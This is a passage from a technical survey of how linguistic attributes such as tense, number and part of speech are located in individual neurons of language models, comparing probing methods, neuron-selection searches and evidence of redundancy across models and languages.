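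They tested two forms of q. In Poisson sampling, each neuron d has a positive weight w_d and enters the subset independently with probability w_d / (1 + w_d). For three neurons with weights 4, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 80%, 50% and 50%, and the subset can have any size from zero to three. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size k, with all sizes equally likely, and then a subset of that size:

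q(C | k) = (product of w_d over the neurons in C) / Z_k

Z_k is the sum of these products over all subsets of size k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If k = 2 in the example, each of the two pairs that include the first neuron has probability 4/9, and the remaining pair has 1/9.

The choice between Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling matters for small subsets. If all 768 neurons have a weight of 1, Poisson sampling draws about 384 of them, with a standard deviation of 14, so the probe practically never trains on a subset as small as 50. Conditional Poisson sampling draws small subsets as often as large ones, but the computation needed for its entropy grows with the square of the number of neurons. Stańczak and colleagues therefore recommend Poisson sampling for large experiments, even though conditional Poisson sampling generally gave better estimates.

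### Differences between class means

Antverg and Belinkov propose a ranking that needs no probe, which they call Probeless. For each value z of an attribute, they compute the mean vector q(z) of all words with that value. Each neuron's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its means, over all pairs of values:

r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

When tense has two values, past and present, one method ranks neurons by how much each neuron's average activation differs between them. This requires only averaging and sorting, so it is much faster than training a classifier or running a greedy search.

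The score ignores how much a neuron varies among words with the same label. It ranks a neuron whose two means differ by 1 above one whose means differ by 0.5, even if the first has a standard deviation of 10 and hardly separates the values, while the second has a standard deviation of 0.1 and separates them almost perfectly. Scale affects probe weights in the opposite direction, since a neuron with larger values needs a smaller weight. Dividing each neuron's values by their standard deviation first removes both effects. *ESSI* (2026), which searches for concepts among features learned by an auxiliary network, rescales the features this way before comparing their means.

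Probeless also scores each neuron on its own, so ten copies of the top-scoring neuron would fill the first ten places in its ranking. Greedy search would select one copy and then a different neuron, because a second copy would add no information.

Probeless and weight ranking both favour neurons whose values differ between labels in a simple, linear way, and they select similar neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on parts of speech in BERT. Probeless and the elastic-net ranking shared up to 66% of their top neurons, while the Gaussian probe's top neurons overlapped little with any other method's.

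A difference of means can also serve as a probe. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) subtracts the mean vector of one class of sentences from that of the other, and uses the resulting direction to test whether 25 models represent grammaticality. This method uses the whole difference vector as the probe, whereas Probeless uses it only to rank neurons.

### A case that defeats greedy search

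Greedy search is exact for k = 1 because it evaluates every neuron. For larger k, it evaluates only sets that contain its earlier choices, so it can miss neurons that are informative only together.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent neurons, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A verb is past if their product is positive and present if it is negative. This is a continuous version of the earlier coin-flip example: neither neuron is informative alone, but the two together determine the tense. Now add two weak neurons, x₃ and x₄, each of which matches the tense for 60% of verbs, with independent errors:

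| Neurons | Information about tense |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone, or x₂ alone | 0 bits |
| x₃ alone, or x₄ alone | 0.03 bits |
| x₃ and x₁, or x₃ and x₂ | 0.03 bits |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.06 bits |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 bit |

Greedy search selects the two weak neurons, one after the other, and ends with 0.06 bits, while the best pair, x₁ and x₂, has 1 bit. With k = 3, it would add x₁ or x₂ by chance and gain no information, and it would complete the pair only at the fourth step. In a real vector with hundreds of weakly informative neurons, the search could select 50 neurons without including x₁ or x₂.

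The fault lies in the search, since the Gaussian probe can use this pair perfectly. Among past-tense verbs, x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign, with a correlation of 2/π, or 0.64. Among present-tense verbs, the correlation is −0.64. The means and variances are identical, so they cancel, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of past tense is

log [p(past | x₁, x₂) / p(present | x₁, x₂)] = 2.14 x₁x₂

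This is positive exactly when the product is positive, so the probe is always right once it has both neurons. A researcher could find them by scoring all 294,528 pairs of BERT neurons, which is practical for a probe that needs no retraining. But there are 75 million triples, and the number of possible sets rises steeply with k.

Methods that rank neurons without a search also fail here. Each neuron has a mean of 0 for both tenses, so Probeless gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0. The best linear probe gives them weights of 0. An MLP trained with the latent-variable method could learn to use their product, but the greedy search after training would still not select the pair.

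Nobody knows how common such arrangements are in language models, partly because the usual methods would not find them. Antverg and Belinkov report a sign that greedy selection misses useful neurons. For small sets of neurons, even a linear classifier did better with the Gaussian probe's greedy ranking than with the ranking from its own weights, but for larger sets the weight ranking did better. They suggest that greedy search overlooks a larger share of the possible subsets as it selects more neurons, and that the Gaussian assumption adds to the problem.

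### Exact search for linear probes

For linear probes, a researcher can sometimes find the best subset without trying them all. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, developed an exact method that handles tens of thousands of examples and tens of thousands of features within minutes. Gurnee and colleagues apply a related algorithm to language models under the name optimal sparse probing. It looks for the weights w and constant b that minimise

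Σ c max(0, 1 − y(w·h + b)) + ‖w‖² / 2ρ

with at most k nonzero weights. The label y is +1 or −1, c gives the two labels equal influence, and ρ sets the strength of an L2 penalty. The loss for a word is zero if the word lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary, and otherwise grows with its distance from where it should be.

The algorithm uses cutting planes. It picks k neurons and finds the best weights for them. The solution also gives a lower bound on the loss of every other choice of k neurons, and this bound, or cut, rules out many choices without testing them. A second program finds the subset for which the cuts allow the lowest loss. The algorithm then finds the best weights for that subset and adds another cut. The search stops when the lower bound reaches the best loss found so far, because no other subset can do better.

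The method is guaranteed only to minimise a penalised loss on the training data, whereas the goal of dimension selection is the best log-likelihood on held-out data. Bertsimas and colleagues found that, on synthetic data, the method recovered exactly the right features only when it had enough examples. The number required grew roughly in proportion to k log(p − k), where p is the number of features. With fewer examples, the search took a long time and returned the wrong set.

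Gurnee and colleagues also filter the neurons before the search, keeping only those with the largest difference in class means. In *ESSI*, this leaves 50 candidates. The result is optimal only among the candidates, and the filter would discard both neurons in the product example. They recommend the exact method only for small k and for researchers who need a guarantee. They suggest adaptive thresholding for covering many values of k, and the difference of means when speed matters most.

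### How good the estimates are

Stańczak and colleagues compared four probes that can score any subset, using the final layer of multilingual BERT and 29 combinations of language and attribute. Two were latent-variable probes, one with Poisson and one with conditional Poisson sampling, and the third was the Gaussian probe. The fourth was Dalvi's linear classifier with unused neurons set to zero, so the comparison tests that classifier and not the ranking by weight. For each size, they drew 100 random subsets of neurons. The table gives average NMI, followed by average accuracy:

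| Neurons | Conditional Poisson | Poisson | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04, 66% | −0.18, 62% | −0.28, 51% | −0.15, 69% |
| 50 | 0.18, 73% | 0.03, 70% | −0.18, 59% | −1.20, 80% |
| 100 | 0.31, 78% | 0.22, 77% | −0.06, 65% | −3.97, 84% |
| 500 | 0.69, 92% | 0.69, 92% | 0.59, 88% | −413.80, 88% |
| 768 | 0.71, 93% | 0.71, 94% | 0.78, 95% | −1,067.08, 87% |

Some of these estimates are negative because the probe's predictions were worse, in bits, than predictions from label frequencies alone. The Gaussian probe's NMI of −1.20 at 50 neurons means that its cross-entropy was 2.2 times the entropy of the label.

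The same probe had the highest accuracy at 50 neurons, which is possible because accuracy does not depend on confidence. Suppose two tenses are equally common, and a probe is right for 80% of verbs but always gives its choice a probability of 99.95%. Each mistake has a loss of 11 bits, so the cross-entropy is 2.2 bits and the NMI is −1.20. If the probe made the same choices with a probability of 80%, its NMI would be 0.28. A second probe that is right for only 73% of verbs, and gives its choices a probability of 73%, has an NMI of 0.16. The scores of the overconfident probe and the second probe are invented, but they are close to the averages for the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes, respectively. Stańczak and colleagues also attribute the Gaussian probe's low NMI to poor calibration, which means that the probabilities it assigns do not match how often it is right.

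The probe becomes so overconfident because the Gaussian formula squares each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Suppose that a neuron averages 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 for past-tense verbs and 2 for present-tense verbs. Occasionally, a past-tense verb has a value of 12, which would almost never happen under a true Gaussian but can happen in real neurons. This value is 12 standard deviations from the mean for past tense but only 6 for present tense, so the probe gives overwhelming odds to the present, and the loss for that verb is about 77 bits. If one verb in 100 is like this, the average loss rises by 0.77 bits, while accuracy drops by only one percentage point. As the subset grows, such errors can accumulate across neurons.

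A few very bad cases dominate the Gaussian probe's average NMI. At 50 neurons, the standard deviation was 2.82, more than twice the size of the average, yet conditional Poisson had the higher NMI in only 58% of the comparisons. The two probes were even at 10 neurons, and conditional Poisson did better in 99% of the comparisons at 250.

The Gaussian probe's accuracy on small subsets of neurons probably has two causes. One, suggested by Stańczak and colleagues, is its curved decision boundaries. The other is that it has the right parameters for each subset if its assumptions hold, whereas the latent-variable probes use one compromise set of weights for all subsets. The linear classifier's weights suit the full vector, on which it had the highest accuracy and NMI of the four probes, but they fail when most of the neurons are missing.

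Random subsets show how well a probe scores arbitrary sets of neurons, but intrinsic studies find their subsets by searching. When Stańczak and colleagues used each probe to select neurons greedily, the Gaussian and conditional Poisson probes did about equally well on small sets, though the Gaussian estimate was slightly higher. On larger sets, the Gaussian estimate was again much lower than the conditional Poisson estimate. The conditional Poisson probe beat the linear classifier at every size. The Gaussian probe is therefore reasonable for finding a handful of neurons but poor for measuring how much information a large set holds.

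To find out how much a shared set of weights costs, Stańczak and colleagues retrained a probe for every random subset. This was too slow for all 29 combinations, so they chose six attributes, each in a different language. They call the retrained probe an upper bound because they expected it to beat the others, but its NMI is still a lower bound on the true value:

| Neurons | Conditional Poisson, NMI | Retrained probe, NMI |
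|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

At 50 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe recovered less than 60% of the information that the retrained probe did, but the gap nearly closes at 500 neurons. Sharing weights across subsets therefore underestimates the information in small subsets more than in large ones, which makes a property look more dispersed than it would if a new probe were trained for each subset.

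## How concentrated linguistic information is

In the widest survey of focal and dispersed information, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2020) ran their Gaussian probe on 36 languages. They compared fastText vectors with the final layer of multilingual BERT, greedily selecting 50 neurons for each attribute in each language. On average, about 10 of fastText's 300 neurons were enough to encode an attribute, compared with about 35 of BERT's 768, and further neurons added little.

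The difference was largest for very small sets of neurons. FastText's two best neurons gave an average NMI of 0.306, about twice BERT's figure, but with 50 neurons the gap was only 0.053. The Indic languages were the only ones where BERT's two best neurons were more informative than fastText's. For some attributes, two fastText neurons provided half as much information as 50 did, whereas BERT gained substantially between 2 and 10 neurons and again between 10 and 50. The two models are closer when neurons are measured as a share of the vector rather than counted, at 3.3% for fastText and 4.6% for BERT.

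The figure of 35 may be too low. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the best estimate from any subset of the selected neurons, so their curve cannot fall. It levels off when additional neurons add no information, but also when the probe can no longer handle more neurons. For grammatical case, they plotted the uncorrected estimates in five languages, and these began to fall partway through the selection. The accuracy results may not rule out a higher figure. The Gaussian probe predicted the labels about as accurately from 50 neurons as from the full vector, but it was less accurate than a linear probe on BERT's full vector.

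### Closed and open word classes

Two years earlier, Dalvi and colleagues had counted neurons for individual labels, such as "noun", in LSTM translation and language models. For each label, they added neurons in order of probe weight, largest first, until these made up 25% of the label's total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that keep gaining new words, each needed several dozen neurons. Closed classes, which are small and fixed, needed far fewer. Question adverbs such as "where" and German postpositions needed fewer than 10, and month names needed only a couple.

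A likely reason is that a neuron can track the individual words in a closed class. In an English–French translation model, the ten words that most activated one neuron were nine names of months and "presidential". Word identity may also explain much of the concentration in other classes. Giving each English word its most common tag was 91.6% accurate, while a probe retrained on the top fifth of the translation model's neurons was 91.2% accurate.

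Some neurons responded to grammar across many words. One neuron had strongly positive activations for third-person singular present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative activations for past-tense verbs. The number of neurons also depended on how finely the labels divided the grammar. Dalvi and colleagues found several neurons for future verbs when singular and plural had separate labels, and these corresponded to a single neuron for the broader label "future".

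The translation models seemed to spread information more evenly than the language models. Probes retrained on the top 10% of neurons beat those retrained on the bottom 10% by an average of 12.8 points in translation models and 25.5 points in language models. Dalvi and colleagues note that this difference could arise because the translation models read sentences in both directions, while the language models read in only one.

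### Differences between tasks and models

In 2020, Durrani and colleagues looked for the smallest set of neurons that came within half a point of the whole network's accuracy. They searched all layers of BERT, ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo, and XLNet, a model of BERT's size with a different training objective. Two of their four tasks were labeling words with parts of speech and with semantic tags (such as "location"). The other two concerned syntax. Chunking divides a sentence into phrases, and CCG supertagging gives each word a detailed label for its role in the sentence.

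| Task | BERT (9,984 neurons) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Syntax required more neurons than word-level properties in every model. The number of neurons did not vary consistently with network size, so the same task could require 4% of the neurons in BERT and 12% of those in ELMo.

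These counts depend heavily on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of two points instead of half a point, the CCG set shrank from 1,500 neurons to 698 in BERT and from 2,365 to 716 in the transformer version of ELMo. More than half of each original set contributed only the last point or two of accuracy. So a property can look focal or dispersed depending on whether the researcher wants most of the information or nearly all of it.

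Part-of-speech tagging required equally large sets of neurons in BERT and XLNet, but information about individual labels was more concentrated in XLNet. Each part of speech in XLNet had a small, mostly separate group of neurons, while each of BERT's neurons contributed to several labels.

The models also differed in which layers contained these neurons. In XLNet and the transformer version of ELMo, the neurons for parts of speech came mostly from the lower layers, and those for CCG labels from the upper layers. BERT's were spread over the whole network, although its CCG neurons were somewhat more concentrated in the final layers. Durrani and colleagues argue that a single probe trained on all layers locates information more precisely than separate probes for each layer. Earlier work had found layers 1, 2 and 3 of the transformer version of ELMo almost equally good for parts of speech, whereas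 the joint probe used mainly layer 1. However, a probe with a penalty on its weights may rely mostly on one layer even when several carry the same information.

### The same neurons in different languages

Multilingual BERT uses the same neurons for all its languages, so researchers can test whether the neurons that encode number in Russian also encode it in Arabic. Stańczak and colleagues used their latent-variable probe to find the 30 most informative neurons for each attribute in each language. The overlap for number was statistically significant among English, Portuguese, Polish, Russian and Arabic. Overlap was also significant for gender, and for case between Russian and Polish.

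In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 43 languages and 14 attributes. They added two sizes of XLM-R, another multilingual model. No base form occurred in both the training and test data. For each attribute, they selected 50 neurons in the last layer and counted how many each pair of languages shared. On average, a pair shared about 10 of the 50 neurons, or 20%.

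Some overlap would occur by chance. Two random sets of 50 neurons out of 768 share 50 × 50 / 768 = 3.3 neurons on average, and the probability that they share exactly m is

P(m) = (50 choose m) × (718 choose 50 − m) / (768 choose 50)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Adding up these probabilities gives the chance of at least a given overlap:

| Shared neurons | Chance for two random sets |
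|---|---|
| 7 or more | 1 in 27 |
| 9 or more | 1 in 310 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,300 |
| 12 or more | 1 in 34,000 |

Stańczak and colleagues estimated these probabilities with a permutation test, which compares the observed overlap with the overlap between randomly drawn sets. For a single pair of languages, seven shared neurons would be significant at the usual 5% level. But there were 666 pairs for grammatical number alone, and about 33 of them could pass at that level by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the pairs by p-value, from smallest to largest, and requires the first to be below 0.05/666, the second below 0.05/665, and so on, stopping at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false positives at or below 5%.

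The correction makes the test much stricter for attributes with many pairs. If it covers each attribute separately, the first pair for number needs 12 shared neurons, while nine are enough for comparison (as in "tall" and "taller"), which has only ten pairs. The average overlap of 10 neurons is three times what chance would produce, yet it would not pass for number. The table shows the share of language pairs with significant overlap for seven of the attributes:

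| Attribute | Pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison | 10 | 20% | 90% | 50% |

The evidence for shared neurons is strongest for number, whose share is high in all three models despite the strict threshold. Overlap was generally lower for attributes with more possible values, and higher between closely related languages. It also rose with the amount of training text in a language. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more text produces better representations, which are more entangled across languages.

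They also conclude that larger models share fewer neurons, perhaps because a small model has to reuse them. The average overlap was lower in XLM-R large than in XLM-R base, and so was the share of significant pairs for most attributes. But for number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs, that share was higher in the large model. Over all 14 attributes, about 30% of pairs were significant in the base model and 42% in the large one. This may be partly because the large model has more neurons per layer (1,024), so chance overlap is lower and a given overlap is more often significant.

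The test assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected by chance. If a probe tends to pick certain neurons whatever the attribute, for example because their values vary more, the neurons selected for different languages will overlap even when the model encodes the attribute in unrelated ways. Comparing the neurons selected for number in one language with those selected for gender in another would show how much overlap arises this way.

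The same neuron may also encode a feature differently in two languages. For example, its activation could be high for plurals in one and low for plurals in the other. Applying a probe trained on one language to another is a more direct test of whether they share a code, because the probe's weights stay fixed. In a 2026 study of grammaticality, Wang and colleagues trained probes on English and applied them to six other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.65 for Russian to 0.83 for Swedish. These probes used a whole layer, so the result supports a shared code but does not tie it to particular neurons.

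Studies that intervene on neurons also find shared neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that models that predict text from left to right use some of the same neurons for agreement in different languages. The neurons involved in agreement were about as sparse in multilingual models as in monolingual ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that different kinds of agreement also share units within a single language model.

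### Neurons in larger models

Many studies of larger models look at a different set of neurons, the hidden units inside each MLP. Gurnee and colleagues studied these units in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 yes-or-no features, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and verb tense, and varied the number of neurons each probe could use.

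On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but the pattern differed between features. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, and others split into finer features with separate neurons. Many stayed the same or changed erratically.

Gurnee and colleagues also found differences between layers. Early layers stored features in superposition, representing more features than they had neurons. For instance, a few neurons together identified the phrase "social security", although each of them also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. Focal information therefore need not be stored in specialised neurons, because the few neurons that carry one property may also carry many others.

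Grammaticality is the most extreme case of concentration so far. Wang and colleagues studied six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They created ungrammatical sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and recorded each model's vectors at the last token of a sentence. A probe restricted to 0.01% of the neurons across all layers still worked well on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 10 neurons, but the number calculated from the models' dimensions ranges from about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B to 16 in Gemma-2-9B.

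Even probes on a whole layer reached areas of only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP, so the standard for "working well" was moderate. The selected neurons came from many layers, especially the last. Probes on random neurons also did better than chance, so the signal is widely distributed, even though a few neurons carry an unusually large share of it.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, found neurons in all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B that were associated with the part of speech of the word the model was about to produce. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to a prediction. In each layer, they kept the 100 neurons that most often ranked among the top contributors for each of four word classes, then removed those without a significant link to word class. A classifier could predict the next word's class from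 which of the remaining neurons were top contributors.

This is weaker evidence about concentration than it may seem. The researchers fixed the maximum number of neurons in advance, so they did not measure how few would be enough. The contribution scores also depend on the model's prediction, so the classifier's input already partly reflects the answer.

The location of linguistic information can also change as a model processes a sentence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examined sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model must choose between "have" and "has". On "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were generally in middle layers and encoded the number of the subject. On "cars", they were in very late layers and encoded the number of the upcoming verb. A probe at one layer and one word would find only part of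 this pattern.

### Unequal values within an attribute

A single count of the neurons for an attribute, such as gender, can hide large differences between its values. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026), a case study of Persian, searched for neurons selective for particular grammatical values. The gender neurons were concentrated in layers 2 and 12, and most responded to the neuter and few to the feminine or masculine.

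In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a similar imbalance in English number. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a vector as a short list of active features. In Pythia-70M, removing the "plural" features from a subject noun made the model produce singular verbs, while the singular features had less effect. They infer that the model marks plurals and uses the singular by default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Marking one value takes fewer features than marking both.

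### Why the counts differ

Some attributes take more neurons than others partly because they have more values. A neuron can separate two genders by being high for one and low for the other, but a third gender needs either a middle range or another neuron. With the latent-variable probe, Stańczak and colleagues found higher NMI for gender in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three. The curves for Russian and Polish also rose more slowly, which suggests that the information is more dispersed. Four languages are a small sample, but the number of values would also help explain why a full set of part-of-speech tags takes hundreds of neurons and tense only a few.

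The evidence on model size is less consistent. Durrani and colleagues found no correlation between a network's size and the number of neurons a task needed, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that sparsity increased with model size. Gurnee and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of size better because the Pythia models they used share a design, while the four models Durrani and colleagues compared also differ in architecture and training objective. The two studies also measured different neurons, so their results do not directly conflict.

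The number of neurons available to choose from also matters. Wang and colleagues chose their handful from tens of thousands or more across all layers, while Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose from 768 in one layer. A larger pool is more likely to contain a few very informative neurons, so a smaller set can be enough even if information is no more concentrated within each layer.

The number of neurons needed to capture a property depends partly on the probe. The Gaussian probe handles large sets of neurons poorly, which makes information look more concentrated, while the latent-variable probe's shared weights make it look more dispersed. Comparisons made with one probe, such as that between fastText and BERT, are more reliable than the absolute counts, although a probe may suit one model's vectors better than another's. The counts also depend on the coordinates, since rotating the vectors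 would change them without removing any information.

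## What a small set of informative neurons proves

The claim that 35 neurons encode tense can mean that a probe can predict tense from those neurons, that it cannot predict tense without them, or that no other set of 35 neurons would predict it as well. Let D be the full set of neurons, C the selected set, and D \ C the neurons outside C. Let s(C) be the score of a probe trained on C alone.

| Claim | What has to be true |
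|---|---|
| C is sufficient | s(C) is about as high as s(D) |
| C is necessary | s(D \ C) is well below s(D) |
| C is unique | s(C′) is below s(C) for every other set C′ of the same size |

In the made-up representation A from earlier, the first of three coordinates matches the tense of 89.6% of verbs and the other two are coin flips. Suppose a third representation is the same as A, except that its second coordinate is a copy of the first. A probe on all three coordinates is 89.6% accurate in both cases, but the first coordinate has a different status in each:

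| Representation | First coordinate alone | The other two together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89.6% | 50% |
| A with a copy | 89.6% | 89.6% |

The first coordinate is sufficient, necessary and unique in A, but only sufficient in the version with a copy. Dimension selection cannot distinguish the two, because the best one, two and three coordinates give 89.6% in both. The curve levels off once the remaining neurons add nothing to the selected ones, but they may still hold the same information as the selected ones. In the version with a copy, I(T; x₂ | x₁) is 0, although I(T; x₂) is 0.52 bits.

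*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020) searches for one minimal set of neurons per task and counts all other neurons as redundant or irrelevant. For parts of speech, the minimal set had fewer than 300 neurons. Someone who wants a smaller model can remove both redundant and irrelevant neurons. But the distinction matters for claims about where the model encodes a property, because only the redundant ones encode it.

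A set can also be unique without being necessary. One neuron may be more informative than any other, yet a hundred weaker ones together may replace it. Conversely, a set with one indispensable neuron and one useless one is necessary but not unique, because any other useless neuron could replace the useless one.

### Masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues tested their ranking by masking, which keeps the trained probe and sets all but the chosen neurons to zero, and by retraining, which fits a new probe to the chosen neurons. The table shows results for the top and bottom 10% of the ranking, which is about 200 neurons at each end in the translation models:

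| Task and model | All neurons | Masked, top | Masked, bottom | Retrained, top | Retrained, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech, translation | 93.5% | 69.8% | 15.8% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| English parts of speech, language model | 92.9% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 85.8% | 62.4% |
| German parts of speech, language model | 92.3% | 39.7% | 16.7% | 87.2% | 41.7% |
| German morphology, translation | 87.3% | 21.8% | 15.7% | 79.3% | 75.4% |

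In the first row, the bottom neurons hold far more information than masking suggests. A new probe trained on them was right 80.6% of the time. Under masking they scored 15.8%, barely above the 14.3% that the English probe scored when heavy penalties had made it stop using the vector. Masking measures how much the trained probe relies on a neuron, and the ranking sorts neurons by that probe's weights, so the bottom neurons are almost bound to score badly under masking.

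Suppose ten identical neurons are each 1 for past tense and 0 for present. A probe that weights them equally computes a total of 10 or 0, with a threshold of 5. If a researcher masks six of them, the total for a past-tense verb is 4, so the probe always predicts "present" and is right half the time. A new probe trained on any one of the ten would be right every time, so the four remaining neurons are sufficient and the six masked ones are unnecessary, even though the masking result suggests otherwise.

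The retrained figures are direct evidence of redundancy. The top and bottom neurons are separate sets, and their accuracies add up to 169.7%, so both probes must be right on at least 69.7% of the test words. The results also limit how necessary the top neurons can be. A new probe using the bottom 20% of the ranking reached 87.2%, so removing the other 80% of the neurons lowers accuracy by only 6.3 points. Removing any smaller group of them should lower it by no more than that.

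The redundant information may be word identity rather than grammar. The simple word lookup scored 91.6%, higher than both retrained English probes, so the bottom neurons may contain only enough information to recognise common words. A control task on the same neurons would have measured this. The amount of redundancy also differs greatly between models and tasks. The top neurons scored 45.5 points higher than the bottom ones in the German language model, but only 3.9 points higher for German morphology in the translation model. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across neurons but skewed towards the top of the ranking.

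### Random sets of the same size

Outperforming the bottom-ranked neurons proves little, because they are an unusually poor set. A random set shows what ordinary neurons can do. In their 2026 study of grammaticality, Wang and colleagues selected 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of each model's neurons. At 0.5%, this was 164 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 753 in Gemma-2-9B. They trained a new probe on each selected set and on each of 30 random sets of the same size, then averaged the results from the random sets. Probes trained on random neurons did better than chance but worse than those trained on the selected neurons, and the gap widened as the sets got smaller.

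Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found that random neurons held up even better for a property outside grammar. They predicted whether a model was about to give a false answer from its MLP neurons at the end of the question. They ranked neurons by how much their average activity differed between true and false answers, and selected about 4,000 per model. These are the areas under the ROC curve for linear probes:

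| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 sets | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low-ranked but highly variable | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The selected neurons did much better than the bottom neurons, but random neurons did slightly better still in all three models. Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a random set of 4,096 shares only about 37 with the selected set. The selected neurons were therefore sufficient, but they were far from the only set that was.

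A simple calculation shows why large random sets of neurons can match small selected ones. Suppose that a neuron's averages for two classes differ by δ standard deviations, and that neurons vary independently. The best linear probe on n such neurons separates the classes by δ√n standard deviations. If δ is 0.5 for selected neurons and 0.1 for ordinary ones, then 16 selected neurons and 400 ordinary ones both separate the classes by 2 standard deviations, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.92. Sixteen ordinary neurons reach only 0.61. Under these assumptions, selected neurons always outperform the same number of ordinary ones. In real language models, this advantage can disappear because neurons that rank highly individually often carry overlapping information.

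Derogar Odolou and colleagues also compared selected sets of 4 to 256 neurons with random sets. Most of the selected neurons came from upper layers, so a random draw from the whole model might do worse only because it included more neurons from lower layers. To control for this, they drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in every model, most clearly in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen. The researchers describe the selected neurons as "efficient coordinates" for a compact probe, not as the only neurons that carry the information.

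Similar results come from other fields. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports that randomly chosen neurons in medical language models often matched selected ones once each set had a few hundred neurons. Nanda and Speicher (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that a random 20% of the neurons in one layer of an image model came within 5% of the whole layer's accuracy. Random sets had to exceed a minimum size, which depended on the task.

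### Groups whose members can replace each other

Redundancy can also occur within a selected set. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested necessity and sufficiency separately by switching off neurons in the model, so their study is an intervention rather than a probing experiment. They examined six MLP neurons, across six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the model's normal and altered next-word probabilities, where 0 means no change.

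Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four neurons that are active in most contexts, and switching off the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. The group was thus necessary, and sufficient as far as those six layers were concerned. The researchers then tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts, with the other MLP neurons in those layers still off:

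| Members of the group left on | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

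If neurons can replace each other, a search's choice among them may be partly accidental. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and French, in the middle layer of multilingual BERT. With their Probeless ranking, the two languages shared 70 neurons, while two random sets would share 13. With the Gaussian probe's greedy ranking, languages had almost no neurons in common. This is probably because greedy search, unlike Probeless, takes only one of several similar neurons, so a small difference in the data can change which one it takes. Low overlap between languages in a greedy search is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different neurons for each.

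### Good rankings and good probes

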